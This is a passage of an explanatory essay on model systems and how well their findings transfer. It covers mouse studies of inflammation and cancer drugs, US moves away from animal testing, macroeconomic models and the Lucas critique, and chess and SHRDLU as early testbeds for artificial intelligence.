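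Sueur argues that better animal experiments would not solve the problem. The measured benefits shrink when researchers make animal studies more rigorous, which he takes as a sign that animals are poor guides. But a smaller benefit in animals is often closer to what doctors see in patients. If a careful experiment shows that a drug hardly helps mice, and it hardly helps people either, the mouse was a good model and the earlier, careless experiments were at fault.

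### Two readings of the same mice

Inflammation is a useful test case because researchers have compared it in mice and people gene by gene. According to *Evidence-Based Translation for the Genomic Responses of Murine Models for the Study*, treatments developed in animals had failed to suppress inflammation in severely injured patients in more than 150 clinical trials.

In 2013 Junhee Seok and colleagues published a comparison of white blood cells from people and mice. The people were 167 patients with severe injuries, 244 with burns, and four healthy volunteers who had received endotoxin, a bacterial poison. The mice had comparable injuries, burns or doses of endotoxin. The researchers identified about 5,000 genes whose activity had changed significantly in the patients and compared those changes with the changes in the matching mouse genes. The squared correlation between the two was between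 0 and 0.1, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Mouse genes changed in the same direction as human ones hardly more often than chance would predict. The squared correlation between patients with burns and patients with other injuries was 0.91.

In 2015, Keizo Takao and Tsuyoshi Miyakawa reanalysed the same data, looking only at genes that had changed significantly in both species. Between 77% and 93% of these genes changed in the same direction, and the correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.68. Squaring those correlations for a rough comparison with Seok's gives 0.18 to 0.46, so part of the apparent contrast comes from reporting a different statistic, though most of it comes from the choice of genes.

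Suppose, for example, that 1,000 genes change in patients. In mice, 200 of them also change, 170 in the same direction as in people. The other 800 don't change in mice, but random measurement error makes half of them appear to change in the same direction as in people and half in the opposite direction. The mouse results would then appear to match for 170 + 400 = 570 of the 1,000 genes, or 57%, which looks like failure, even though 85% of the genes that change in both species match.

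A scientist who works with mice usually needs to know what share of the changes she sees in them also occur in patients. If another 300 genes changed only in mice, she would see 500 changes, of which 170, or 34%, would also occur in patients in the same direction. Seok's team chose genes by what happens in people. Takao and Miyakawa's selection also requires human results, so a researcher with only mouse data couldn't apply it, which is the extrapolator's circle again.

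Critics attacked both papers. H. Shaw Warren and other members of Seok's team objected that Takao and Miyakawa had left out the genes that respond in only one species. That objection is fair, but choosing genes that change in both species doesn't force them to change in the same direction, so the selection alone doesn't explain the high agreement among those genes. Tal Shay, James Lederer and Christophe Benoist sided with Takao and Miyakawa, and accused Seok's team of comparing data that weren't comparable. Others pointed out that Seok's mice came from a single inbred strain, and that the white cells in human blood are mostly neutrophils while those in mouse blood are mostly lymphocytes. Even if each type of white cell responded identically in both species, the averages would differ. *Preclinical septic shock research* adds that laboratory mice are usually young and of one sex, whereas sepsis,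 a life-threatening reaction to infection, affects people of all ages.

In *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research using gene set enrichment*, Weidner and colleagues (2016) criticised both teams' methods for leaving too much to the analyst's judgement. Weidner's group compared whole sets of related genes, which avoids having to decide how large a change in a single gene must be to count. According to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*, they found that only some of the mouse models resembled human disease.

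This is more plausible than either general verdict. *Inflammatory findings on species extrapolations*, a 2013 commentary, concluded from Seok's results that there was no reason to expect a better match in any other field of medicine. But a comparison of blood cells after injury can't show how well mice predict a drug's effect on bones. The failed trials are better evidence than the correlations that mice are a poor guide to treating inflammation, because the trials tested whether treatments worked in patients.

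### Folkman's drugs

In cancer research, one idea transferred to people but the most exciting result did not. In 1971 Judah Folkman, a surgeon in Boston, proposed that a tumour can't grow beyond a few millimetres unless new blood vessels supply it. He suggested treating cancer by blocking angiogenesis, the growth of new vessels.

Judah Folkman's laboratory found two natural proteins, angiostatin and endostatin, that block the growth of blood vessels feeding tumours in mice. In 1997 Thomas Boehm, Folkman and colleagues reported treating mice with endostatin until their tumours had almost vanished, stopping until the tumours grew back, and then resuming treatment. The tumours never became resistant. After two to six rounds, depending on the type of cancer, they stayed tiny without further treatment. When the *New York Times* put the drugs on its front page in May 1998, shares in EntreMed, the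 company developing them, rose more than fourfold in a day before falling back.

Trials of endostatin in people began in 1999. The drug proved very safe, but only a few patients' tumours shrank, and not by much. Matthew Kulke and colleagues then gave it to 42 patients with advanced neuroendocrine tumours, which arise in hormone-producing cells. In 2006 they reported that none of the 40 patients whose scans they could assess had a significant reduction in tumour size. China approved a modified version in 2005 for use with chemotherapy against lung cancer, after a trial in which it delayed tumour growth by a few months. The FDA has never approved endostatin.

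A common explanation is that the mice had fast-growing tumours that researchers had implanted under the skin days earlier. Such tumours depend on immature blood vessels. A patient's tumour may have been growing for years, and many of its vessels are mature and harder to disrupt.

Folkman's general idea did carry over from mice to people, but the size of the effect did not. In 1993, researchers at the company Genentech showed that an antibody against VEGF, a protein that makes blood vessels grow, slowed human tumours implanted in mice. Herbert Hurwitz and colleagues later tested a version of that antibody, bevacizumab, in a trial of 813 patients with advanced bowel cancer. Their results, published in 2004, showed that patients who received it with chemotherapy lived for a median of 20.3 months, compared with 15.6 months for those who received chemotherapy alone. The FDA approved bevacizumab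 that year, though tumours in patients usually do become resistant.

Thalidomide, another of the drugs, succeeded partly for a reason nobody had foreseen. Folkman's laboratory showed in 1994 that it blocks the growth of blood vessels in rabbits' eyes, and Folkman later suggested trying it against multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. About a third of the patients in the first large trial responded. Biologists have since found that thalidomide acts on myeloma cells directly, by making them destroy proteins they need. It doesn't do this in mice because their version of its target protein is slightly different, so a test on mouse myeloma could have led researchers to discard a useful drug.

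### US policy on replacing animal tests

American health agencies have begun to move away from animal research. In April 2025, the NIH (2025) announced that it would give priority to human-based methods, citing the uncertain record of animal research on Alzheimer's disease and cancer. In July, it stopped issuing funding calls limited to animal models (NIH, 2025). Scientists can still get money for animal experiments, but they have to show why no other method would do (NIH, 2025). A new office to promote the alternatives followed in June 2026, and the NIH (2026) again cited differences between animals and humans as a reason.

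In its 2025 roadmap, the FDA aimed to make animal studies "the exception rather than the norm" in safety testing within three to five years. In December 2025, the agency proposed letting companies that develop certain antibodies replace six-month monkey studies with three-month ones, supplemented by other evidence. The FDA (2026) issued a rule on 21 September that replaces terms such as "animal studies" with "nonclinical studies" throughout its drug regulations. The rule doesn't ban animal tests or change how much evidence a company needs. According to the National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026), it will take effect on 4 February 2027 unless the agency withdraws it after significant objections. The FDA acknowledges in the rule that animals may remain important where harm arises from interactions between organs.

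Both agencies appeal mainly to transferability. The FDA's two reports state that over 90% of drugs that appear safe in animals fail to win approval, mostly because of problems that emerge in people. The agencies also appeal to productivity. A typical antibody programme uses 144 monkeys at up to $50,000 each, or up to $7.2 million in total. That is only about 1% of the $650–750 million that the FDA says such a drug costs to develop, so the time saved probably matters more than the price of the animals. Animal welfare is a further reason, independent of either condition.

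The 90% failure rate is weaker evidence against animal tests than it looks. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate drugs would succeed in people, and that animal tests pass 45 of those 50 along with 405 of the other 950. Nine out of ten drugs that pass will fail in people, even though the tests removed more than half of the bad candidates and kept nearly all the good ones. Drugs that fail in people have usually passed tests on cells as well.

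The FDA's 2026 report is also selective. It cites Seok's comparison of mice and patients but not Takao and Miyakawa's reanalysis. It states that tests on human blood and immune cells can now predict reactions like the one to TGN1412, but the paper it cites on TGN1412 describes whole-blood tests in its title as "poorly predictive" of that reaction. Using human cells avoids the difference between species, but researchers still have to show that results from a chip or dish hold in a whole person.

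The FDA does not always require that proof beforehand. Officials told reporters in March 2026 that companies could submit results from methods that nobody has formally validated, and that animal testing would not disappear entirely (Fierce Biotech, *FDA, NIH pledge more flexibility and $150M investment for animal testing alternatives*). The roadmap suggested that the agency could get better evidence by randomly assigning new drugs to three or six months of animal testing, with or without predictions from artificial intelligence, and comparing the costs and benefits for people and animals.

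## Economic models used as laboratories

Macroeconomists study the output, employment and prices of whole economies. Unlike a drug company, which can eventually try its product on patients, a central bank can't raise interest rates in half of a country and use the other half for comparison. The Minneapolis Fed's *Modern macroeconomic models as tools for economic policy* argues that there is no sensible way to run large experiments on whole economies, so macroeconomists have to run them inside models.

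In the best-known version of this argument, the economist Robert Lucas wrote in 1980 that theorists should provide artificial economies as laboratories for cheaply testing policies that would be too expensive to try on real ones. *Models as Laboratories* (Sergi, 2017) quotes his view that a useful model has to be "artificial, abstract, patently 'unreal'". Lucas judged a model by how well it imitates the fluctuations of a real economy, and he added that what counts as a better imitation depends on the question.

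### Small economies with their own money

In *What Economists Do*, a talk to graduating students in 1988, Lucas described how he would cause a depression if he were free to experiment. He chose Kennywood Park, an amusement park in Pittsburgh, because it has its own monetary system. Visitors buy tickets at the gate and pay for the rides with them. If the cashiers gave fewer tickets per dollar one morning, but each ride still took the same number of tickets, visitors would take fewer rides and the operators would need fewer staff.

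A baby-sitting co-operative on Capitol Hill in Washington ran an economic experiment by accident. Its members, about 150 couples, paid each other with coupons called scrip, each worth half an hour of baby-sitting. In *Monetary Theory and the Great Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op Crisis*, Sweeney and Sweeney (1977), who were members, described what happened when the co-op ran short of scrip. Most couples wanted to keep some coupons in reserve, so they stayed at home and offered to sit. But a couple could earn a coupon only when another couple went out. Soon hardly anyone was going out or finding work as a sitter, although the members were as willing and able to look after children as before. A rule that couples had to go out at least twice a month didn't help. When the co-op issued more coupons, members felt able to spend them, which gave others the chance to earn.

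Paul Krugman made the story of the babysitting co-op famous and wrote in Slate in 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, that it had changed his life. He used it to explain why Japan's economy remained weak even with interest rates near zero. Suppose that couples want to earn coupons in winter and spend them in summer, and that the co-op lends coupons at interest. Even if it lends them at zero interest, too few people may want to go out in winter. One remedy is to announce that five hours of credit earned in winter will buy only four hours of babysitting in summer, which is a form of inflation.

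The popular version of the co-op story omits some details. Marginal Revolution's *The baby sitting co-op story, examined in light of the original source* (2011) points out that the scrip shortage began because the co-op itself took in more than it spent, like a government running a budget surplus, and that the co-op later issued too much scrip. Because its rules fixed the price at one coupon per half hour, the excess led to a shortage of sitters instead of higher prices. kitchen table math's *boom and bust* (2011) quotes the Sweeneys' remark that few members saw the problem as monetary and most thought others weren't doing their part. Asad Zaman (2021) considers the Sweeneys' analysis intuitive and heuristic, and reports that a formal model of the co-op gives some surprising results.

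The co-op is an unusually easy model system to understand because it had one service, one price and no banks. It shows that a shortage of money is enough to cause a recession among people who are able and willing to work. But it can't explain why prices in a real economy fail to fall when money is short, because a rule kept the co-op's price from falling.

### One household in place of millions

Most macroeconomic models used as laboratories consist only of equations. The simplest in common use treat all households as a single average household, called the representative agent. The version below is called New Keynesian because its firms are slow to change their prices.

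Each quarter the household can spend another pound or save it and have 1 + r pounds next quarter, where r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. On the best plan it gains nothing by moving a pound from one quarter to the other, so

C^(−γ) = (1 + r)/(1 + ρ) × C′^(−γ)

C is spending this quarter, and a prime marks the value that people expect next quarter. C^(−γ) is the benefit of one more pound of spending, which falls as spending rises, and γ sets how quickly it falls. The household counts benefits next quarter for slightly less, and ρ measures this impatience. Taking logarithms turns the condition into the first of the model's three equations:

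c = c′ − (i − π′ − ρ)/γ

π = βπ′ + κc

i = ρ + φπ + e

Here c is the percentage by which spending exceeds its normal level, i is the interest rate that the central bank sets, and π is inflation. In the first equation, the household spends more now if the real rate, i − π′, is low. In the second, firms raise prices faster if they expect inflation (β is slightly below 1) or if demand is strong. A small κ means that prices respond weakly to demand. In the third, the central bank raises the interest rate by φ points for each point of inflation, and e is an unexpected departure from this rule.

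Suppose the central bank surprises everyone by setting the interest rate 0.25 percentage points a quarter, or one point a year, below the level its rule prescribes, and that this departure halves every quarter. Let γ = 1, κ = 0.1, φ = 1.25, ρ = 0.5% and β = 0.995. Inflation rises by 0.08 points, and the rule raises the interest rate in response, so the rate falls by only 0.15 points overall. People expect inflation next quarter to be 0.04 points higher than normal, so the real rate falls by 0.19 points. The real rate is still 0.10 points below normal in the next quarter, 0.05 in the one after, and so on. These amounts add up to just under 0.4, so the household initially spends just under 0.4% more than normal. Firms hire people to meet the demand, and income rises by the same percentage.

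The household could be spending more because saving has become less attractive or because its income has risen. Kaplan, Moll and Violante (2018), in *Monetary Policy According to HANK*, separated the two. They define the direct effect as the change in spending that would occur if the household's income stayed the same, and the indirect effect as the rest. In a version of the model with completely fixed prices, the direct effect accounts for a share

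η/(ρ + η)

of the total, where η is the speed at which the interest rate returns to normal. With η at 0.5 and ρ at 0.005, the share is 99%.

Income matters so little because the household spreads any temporary gain over its whole future. If it receives an extra $100, it spends only about 50 cents in the first quarter. But when the US government sent real households payments of about $500 to $1,000 in 2001 and 2008, they spent roughly 15–25% of the money within the quarter, not counting durable goods such as cars.

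### Many unequal households

In their heterogeneous agent New Keynesian (HANK) model, Kaplan and his coauthors replaced the single household with many different ones. Each household's earnings fluctuate unpredictably, and it can't insure against this. It can keep money in a liquid account that pays 2% a year, or in illiquid assets such as housing, which pay 5.7% but are costly to buy and sell. The economists chose the model's settings to match American data on wealth. About three in ten households have no liquid savings, and two-thirds of these own illiquid assets. On average, the model's households spend 16% of a $500 payment within the quarter.

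The table compares the models. Its last column shows the percentage by which consumption rises for each percentage point the central bank cuts from the quarterly real interest rate.

| Model | Direct share | Total response |
|---|---|---|
| One household, simplest version | 99% | 2.0 |
| One household, with capital and government debt | 94% | 2.1 |
| Savers and spenders, with capital and government debt | 50% | 2.8 |
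| Unequal households, government passes on its interest savings | 19% | 2.9 |
| Unequal households, government debt absorbs most of the savings | 42% | 1.7 |

In the main version of the model with unequal households, higher wages account for 51% of the response of spending to a lower interest rate and government payments for 32%, while changes in the value of shares and other illiquid assets subtract 2%. Households without liquid savings can't spend more by saving less, so the lower rate hardly affects them directly, but they spend much of any extra income. Households with savings have a reason to spend more now, but they also earn less interest, and some move money into assets with better returns.

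An economy with a single household can be seen as a model system for one with unequal households. The finding that each percentage point cut from the interest rate raises consumption by a few per cent carried over, at least roughly, but the finding about how the cut works did not. In the one-household model, it makes no difference how the government uses the money it saves when interest rates fall, because the household's gain from lower taxes exactly offsets the interest it loses. With unequal households, the total response of consumption falls by almost half if the government uses most of the savings to reduce its debt.

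This was a test of one model against another, and economists can't observe the direct share in a real economy. The larger model is more trustworthy on this point because it comes close to the facts on which the answer depends, above all how much people spend when their income rises. It is also much harder to work with, since economists have to solve it by computer. The model with savers and spenders is a compromise. In its simplest form, 30% of households spend whatever they earn and the rest behave like the single household, so the direct share is 0.7 × 99%, or 69%. This simple calculation gives part of the drop from 99%, but not the full drop to 19%.

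Three of the same economists later examined how much the result depends on the model's details. Alves, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) reported in *A Further Look at the Propagation of Monetary Policy Shocks in HANK* that most of the response remains indirect if firms find it costly to adjust their capital. But investment and wages then rise less, the price of capital rises more, and more of the gains go to wealthy shareholders. They also let a boom raise some people's earnings more than others', which made the total response larger or smaller depending on how they estimated the differences. Within this family of models, the large indirect share therefore seems fairly secure, but its division between wages and wealth does not.

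### The Lucas critique

Economists who forecast the effect of a new policy often have to extrapolate from data on the same economy under an old policy. Lucas argued in 1976 that these forecasts can fail even if the statistics are accurate, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes.

His main example was the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. Suppose that it arises because an unexpected rise in prices leads firms to hire more people:

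u = 5 − 0.5(π − πe)

where u is the unemployment rate, π is inflation and πe is the inflation people expect, all in per cent. As long as people expect 2%, an economist who plots unemployment against inflation will find the line u = 6 − 0.5π. A government might read off this line that 8% inflation would bring unemployment down to 2%. At first it would. But once people expect 8%, unemployment returns to 5%. If inflation then slows to 6% before expectations adjust, unemployment rises to 6%, and both rates are higher than they were at the start.

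In the 1970s, the United States and several other developed countries had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time. The Mercatus Center's *The Legacy of Trailblazing Economist Robert Lucas* notes that Lucas was building on earlier arguments by Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps. Lucas's *An Equilibrium Model of the Business Cycle* (1975) states that judging a proposed policy requires imagining how people will behave in a situation that nobody has observed. To do this, economists have to know how people made decisions in the past and how the policy would change their decisions.

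The Lucas critique implies that a regularity found under one policy will transfer to another only if it depends on something that the change in policy does not affect. Lucas recommended building models from people's preferences and the available technology, then working out how people would behave under each policy. The model of savers and spenders fails this test because it fixes the share of spenders at 30% whatever the government does. In the model with unequal households, people decide how much to keep in liquid savings, so the share with no liquid savings can change.

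But meeting Lucas's condition isn't enough. The single-household model also meets it, since the household works out a new best plan for every policy, yet the model still misrepresents how a rate cut works. Preferences may also change with policy, as when years of high unemployment alter people's attitudes to work.

### Whether the assumptions have to be true

Some economic models treat a country as a single immortal household, though nobody believes this is true. Friedman defended such assumptions in a 1953 essay, arguing that economists should judge a theory by whether it predicts what it is meant to predict. For example, a theory that assumes an expert billiards player calculates angles with complicated formulas will predict his shots well, even though he does no such calculation, because he makes roughly the shots he would make if he did.

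The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in 1992 with the example of someone buying a used car. She cares only about how the car will perform, but she would be foolish not to look under the bonnet, because a test drive can't show how it will do on other roads. Similarly, someone who wanted to know only whether consumption rises after the rate cut could use a model with one household or with many. But if the government stops passing on its interest savings, the two models' predictions differ, and it matters which one describes households more accurately.

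According to Sergi, Lucas did not take a model's assumptions to describe the real world in his published work, but in his unpublished writings he treated them as analogies of real causes. The second view fits his idea of a laboratory better, because an experiment on an artificial economy is informative about a new policy only if similar causes operate in the real economy. Galbács (2021), in *What did it take for Lucas to set up 'useful' analogue systems*, likewise argues that Lucas did not think predictive success alone made a model useful.

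Robert Sugden proposed a looser standard in 2000, describing economic models as "credible worlds", imaginary places that could be real given what we know about how the world works. Schelling's grid of black and white agents is one of his examples. In Sugden's view, we generalise from a model city to real cities much as we generalise from several real cities to another. His account describes well how economists use such models, but credibility is a weak guide to truth. A model can seem credible to economists because they were trained on similar ones, just as biologists can find an organism plausible as a model before they have much evidence about it. On its own, a credible world gives only a how-possibly explanation.

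Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, argued in 2017 that macroeconomists need at least five kinds of model. Foundational models make a deep theoretical point. Toy models give a quick understanding of a problem, and forecasting models only have to forecast well. Policy models have to fit the data closely enough for a central bank to use them. Blanchard reserved dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models for exploring, in a common framework, what follows from particular imperfections in the economy. The single-household and unequal-household models both belong to this class. Blanchard considers it a mistake to expect one model to do everything, just as Levins thought that no single model could maximize generality, realism and precision at once.

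A modeller can excuse almost any failure by saying that the model was meant for something else. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks consulted DSGE models about policy, and most of those models had no banks that could fail. Robert Solow, a Nobel laureate, told the US Congress in 2010 that the models treated the economy as if it were a single, consistent person carrying out a long-term plan. A model with only one person can't represent borrowers defaulting on lenders or panic spreading from one person to another.

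This criticism is right about the crisis itself, because a model without fragile banks can't show how a banking panic spreads. But the omission doesn't refute what the models imply about small changes in interest rates in normal times. After 2008 many economists added banks and unequal households to their models. Kaplan and colleagues point out that when interest rates reached zero, central banks had to use instruments with little or no past evidence. They had to extrapolate, and using a model at least required them to state their assumptions.

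### Measuring how well a theory transfers

Economists argue about how well theories hold in new settings more often than they measure it. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) measured it for theories of how people choose between risky options. They fit a theory to data from one setting, or domain, and recorded the transfer error, which is how wrong its predictions were in another domain.

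Some domains are harder to predict than others, so a second measure divides the transfer error by the lowest error that any of the compared methods achieves when fitted to the new domain itself. A result of 2 means that the transferred theory's error is twice that minimum. A third measure, transfer deterioration, divides the transfer error by the same theory's error when refitted to the new domain, which shows how much researchers would gain by collecting data there. All three cover only predictive accuracy, so they are narrower than transferability.

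Andrews and colleagues tested two economic theories on data from 14 papers with 44 groups of people. Participants stated the sure amount of money they considered as good as a lottery ticket with two possible prizes. Expected utility theory, in the form they used, has a single adjustable number, which describes how the value of an extra dollar falls as a person has more. Cumulative prospect theory has four adjustable numbers and also allows for people giving too much or too little weight to a probability. They compared these theories with two "black boxes", statistical methods that fit patterns in data without economic assumptions. One was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

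When they fitted and tested the methods on the same group of people, both black boxes beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. The margin was small. On average, prospect theory's error was 6% larger than the random forest's, and expected utility theory's was 21% larger. The order changed when they fitted each method to one group and tested it on another. They ranked the results for all pairs of groups and compared the errors with the best achievable.

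| Method | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative prospect theory | 1.02 | 2.62 |
| Random forest | 1.02 | 6.42 |

At its best, the random forest transferred as well as prospect theory, but it sometimes failed much more badly.

The black boxes did badly mainly when the new group faced different lotteries, which suggests that the main problem was not that they had learned quirks of particular groups. Andrews and colleagues could check this because, in the study reported in one of the papers, people in 30 countries were offered nearly the same 27 lotteries. When they used only those data, the transfer errors of all the methods were practically the same.

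Their simplified example shows why. Suppose people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. A decision tree trained only on this lottery will predict $3 for every other lottery too. Expected utility theory can fit the same answer by adjusting its one parameter. Now suppose a second lottery pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. Expected utility theory predicts just under $11, because it calculates a lottery's value from its prizes and probabilities. The tree still predicts $3, although the worst possible prize is $10.

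The theories' advantage shrank when the black boxes could learn from three groups instead of one, so they may catch up given data from enough different settings. Prospect theory's success is also weaker evidence for its psychology than it seems. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, found that a version with three adjustable numbers captured 95% of the possible improvement over a naive prediction for one set of 25 lotteries. They warned that it might be flexible enough to fit most patterns of answers, including ones no real person would give.

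These data come from experiments in which people valued lotteries, so they can't show whether a macroeconomic model with one household or many predicts the effect of a rate cut. The basic method also treats the groups as random draws from a common pool. Andrews and colleagues consider this unlikely to hold for an economy before and after a policy change, which is the case that worried Lucas. They suggest that economists could still apply the method if they had many independent pairs of periods, each with data from before and after a change. The lottery data covered 44 groups of people, but few countries have made the same large policy change under similar conditions.

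## Chess and block worlds as model systems of intelligence

The founders of artificial intelligence wanted to understand intelligence in general, but nobody knew how to measure it, whereas economists can at least compare their models with real economies. Many of the founders therefore studied small, orderly domains in which success was easy to recognise. They learned a great deal about chess and a simulated table of toy blocks, but critics argue that little of it applied to other domains.

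### Why researchers chose chess

When the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify using expensive computer time for chess at a Soviet physics institute in 1965, he called chess the *Drosophila*, or fruit fly, of artificial intelligence. Ensmenger (2011) reports in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* that Kronrod eventually lost his post as director because physicists complained that he was squandering the institute's computer. The economist Herbert Simon used the comparison in print in 1973, and John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", also adopted it.

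Claude Shannon, who in 1950 published the first article on programming a computer to play chess, chose the game because its moves and goal are exactly defined and because it is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. Chess players had also been writing down their games for generations, so programmers had a large stock of openings, complete games and puzzles to test a program on. Trials also needed few computing resources. In 1976 Peter Jennings wrote a chess program that fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory.

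Players also had numerical ratings. In the system devised by Arpad Elo, a player rated D points above an opponent should score on average

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 200 points therefore means an expected score of about 0.76. A programmer could change one part of a program, let it play a few hundred games and find out whether the change had helped. Researchers working on language or reasoning had no comparable measure.

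Draughts and Go have exact rules too. Ensmenger argues that researchers chose chess largely because it already had notation, ratings, tournaments and a literature, much as the fruit fly owed part of its success to the tools that geneticists built for it. Chess was also prestigious. Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". This prestige made chess a plausible model of intelligence, but it was not evidence that findings about chess would apply to other kinds of thinking.

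### How a program searches

No computer can work out every possible game of chess. With about 38 legal moves per turn and 84 turns in a typical game, there are more than 10^132 possible sequences. A program therefore looks a few turns ahead and scores each position it reaches, for example by counting a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. Positive scores favour White. The program assumes that White will choose the move with the highest score and Black the one with the lowest, a procedure known as minimax.

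Suppose that White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each.

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value to White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 1 | not examined | not examined | 1 at most |
| C | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Move A guarantees White 3 points. Black's first reply to B leaves White with only 1, so B can't be better than A, and the program skips the other two replies. C guarantees 4, so the program plays C after scoring seven positions instead of nine. If it had started with C, it would have rejected A and B after one reply each and scored only five positions.

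This shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, never changes the program's choice of move, and it saves much more work in a longer search. With 38 moves per turn, a program looking four turns ahead must score about 2.1 million positions without pruning, but fewer than 2,900 with pruning if it happens to try the best moves first. However, the program doesn't consider anything beyond the last turn it examines, so a four-turn search may choose a move that wins a pawn on the third turn but loses the queen on the sixth.

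Shannon expected this method to be slow and to play badly. He preferred a selective program that would examine only promising moves, as people do. But minimax programs improved as computers got faster, and during the 1970s programmers who wanted to win tournaments almost completely abandoned selective search.

### Deep Blue and the racing flies

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It had 480 custom chips and examined 200 million positions a second, which let it look about six to eight moves ahead.

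Deep Blue's win refuted the assumption that had made chess seem important, by showing that a machine could play at the highest level without being intelligent in any general sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had already drawn this conclusion in 1996, when he said that a player could bypass deep thinking in chess, just as people can fly without flapping wings. Others were less sure what had happened. AAAI's 1997 workshop on the match, *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov*, included a paper entitled "Does Deep Blue use AI?"

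In *AI as Sport*, published a month after the match, McCarthy (1997) complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. He wrote that there would have been some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

McCarthy named three things human players do that programs would need to do to solve harder problems. People discard most moves without examining them, notice when a move resembles one that failed in a similar position, and divide the board into regions they analyse partly separately. Early programs did the first two, but programmers dropped both once computers were fast enough to manage without them. To illustrate the third, he suggested imagining chess on a board 8 squares deep and 32 wide. People would play it almost as well as ordinary chess because they would divide up the board,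 while the programs of the time would face so many possible moves that they couldn't look far ahead.

### SHRDLU and the world of blocks

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) instead built "micro-worlds", domains so small that a programmer could supply all the relevant knowledge. The most famous micro-world program was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his doctorate. It controlled a simulated robot arm above a table of coloured blocks and pyramids, and a person talked to it by typing ordinary English.

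*Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) gives examples of what SHRDLU could do with a vocabulary of about 200 words. A person could tell it to find a block bigger than the one it was holding and put that block in the box. It could answer questions about what it had done and why. It could also accept new facts, such as which blocks the person liked, and use them in later reasoning.

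SHRDLU used grammar, word meanings and reasoning together to interpret each sentence. If someone asked, "Is there a block on a green table?" and then, "What color is it?", SHRDLU interpreted "it" as the block, because the person evidently knew the color of the table. If the first question had been about a green block on a table, "it" would have meant the table.

Winograd had reasons to expect his method to work for subjects other than blocks. He argued that attempts at automatic translation had failed because the computer lacked knowledge of the subject being discussed. In his example, city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated revolution". To work out who "they" are, a reader has to know something about councilmen and revolutionaries. Winograd gave SHRDLU the equivalent knowledge about blocks. Its language programs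 didn't depend on any particular subject, so in principle he could replace the knowledge of blocks with knowledge of something else. He reported that the programs had already been adapted to other uses.

### Dreyfus's objection

Researchers at MIT hoped to make micro-worlds gradually more realistic and then combine them until they approached the everyday world. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988) that this could not work. They accepted that physicists can study a simple, isolated system and then add others to it, because the same laws govern the parts and the whole. But they denied that everyday life is made of separable parts. In their view, business or the theatre makes sense only against a background of human concerns that people already share. A program might store every seat number and ticket price in a theatre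 and still be unable to explain why a man would leave in the middle of the play if his child fell ill. The Dreyfuses concluded that combining micro-worlds would never supply this background, because each micro-world leaves it out.

The disagreement is about whether programmers could write the background down as facts and rules. Marvin Minsky, who led the MIT work with Seymour Papert, once thought that a few hundred thousand facts might be enough. In *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, Dreyfus (1998) illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical program that reasons about birthday presents. It might use the rule that a child who already has something doesn't want another one. The rule is false for dollar bills, marbles and cookies, and these exceptions have exceptions, such as a child with too many marbles. The Dreyfuses suspected that common sense is largely a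 skill that people acquire by dealing with a vast number of particular cases.

Later history mostly supports the Dreyfuses on this point. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project whose staff wrote out millions of everyday facts by hand, but it never achieved general common sense. Current chat assistants can answer many everyday questions, including Winograd's about the councilmen, but their developers trained neural networks on huge amounts of text instead of joining micro-worlds together. These assistants also show that a computer can acquire a good deal of common sense without a human upbringing. That would refute a stronger version of the objection, but the Dreyfuses thought that neural networks deserved another chance.

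### The streetlight objection

One objection to model systems is that researchers choose them because findings come easily, whether or not those findings hold in the target system. A researcher who does this is like the drunk in an old joke who looks for his lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there.

Looking under the lamp can be sensible. Suppose the keys have a 10% chance of being under the lamp, where a search takes five minutes, and a 90% chance of being in a dark park, where it takes five hours. Each minute of searching has a 2% chance of success under the lamp and a 0.3% chance in the park, so the drunk should start under the lamp. He would be wrong to stay there after the first five minutes, and he would be especially likely to do so if passers-by paid him for every square metre of pavement he searched.

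In chess, too, the rewards came to depend on winning games. From 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion. In the 1970s, McCarthy recalls, he told an official at the US military's research agency that a student's program for finding checkmates contributed to the recognition of complex patterns in general. The official accepted this but asked that the student's dissertation not mention the agency's support.

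Researchers used success at chess to answer objections about intelligence in general. After Hubert Dreyfus mocked the chess programs of the 1960s, they arranged for him to play one, and he lost. A bulletin for AI researchers celebrated the result. But Dreyfus had never claimed to be a good player, and his defeat had no bearing on whether the methods would work outside chess.

### The system or its use

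Research that used chess differently can show whether chess itself was at fault. In 1973 William Chase and Simon showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master replaced about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did no better than the beginner. Chase and Simon concluded that masters remember real positions well because they recognise familiar groups of pieces, not because they have better memories in general. Psychologists later found similar effects in bridge players and electronics technicians.

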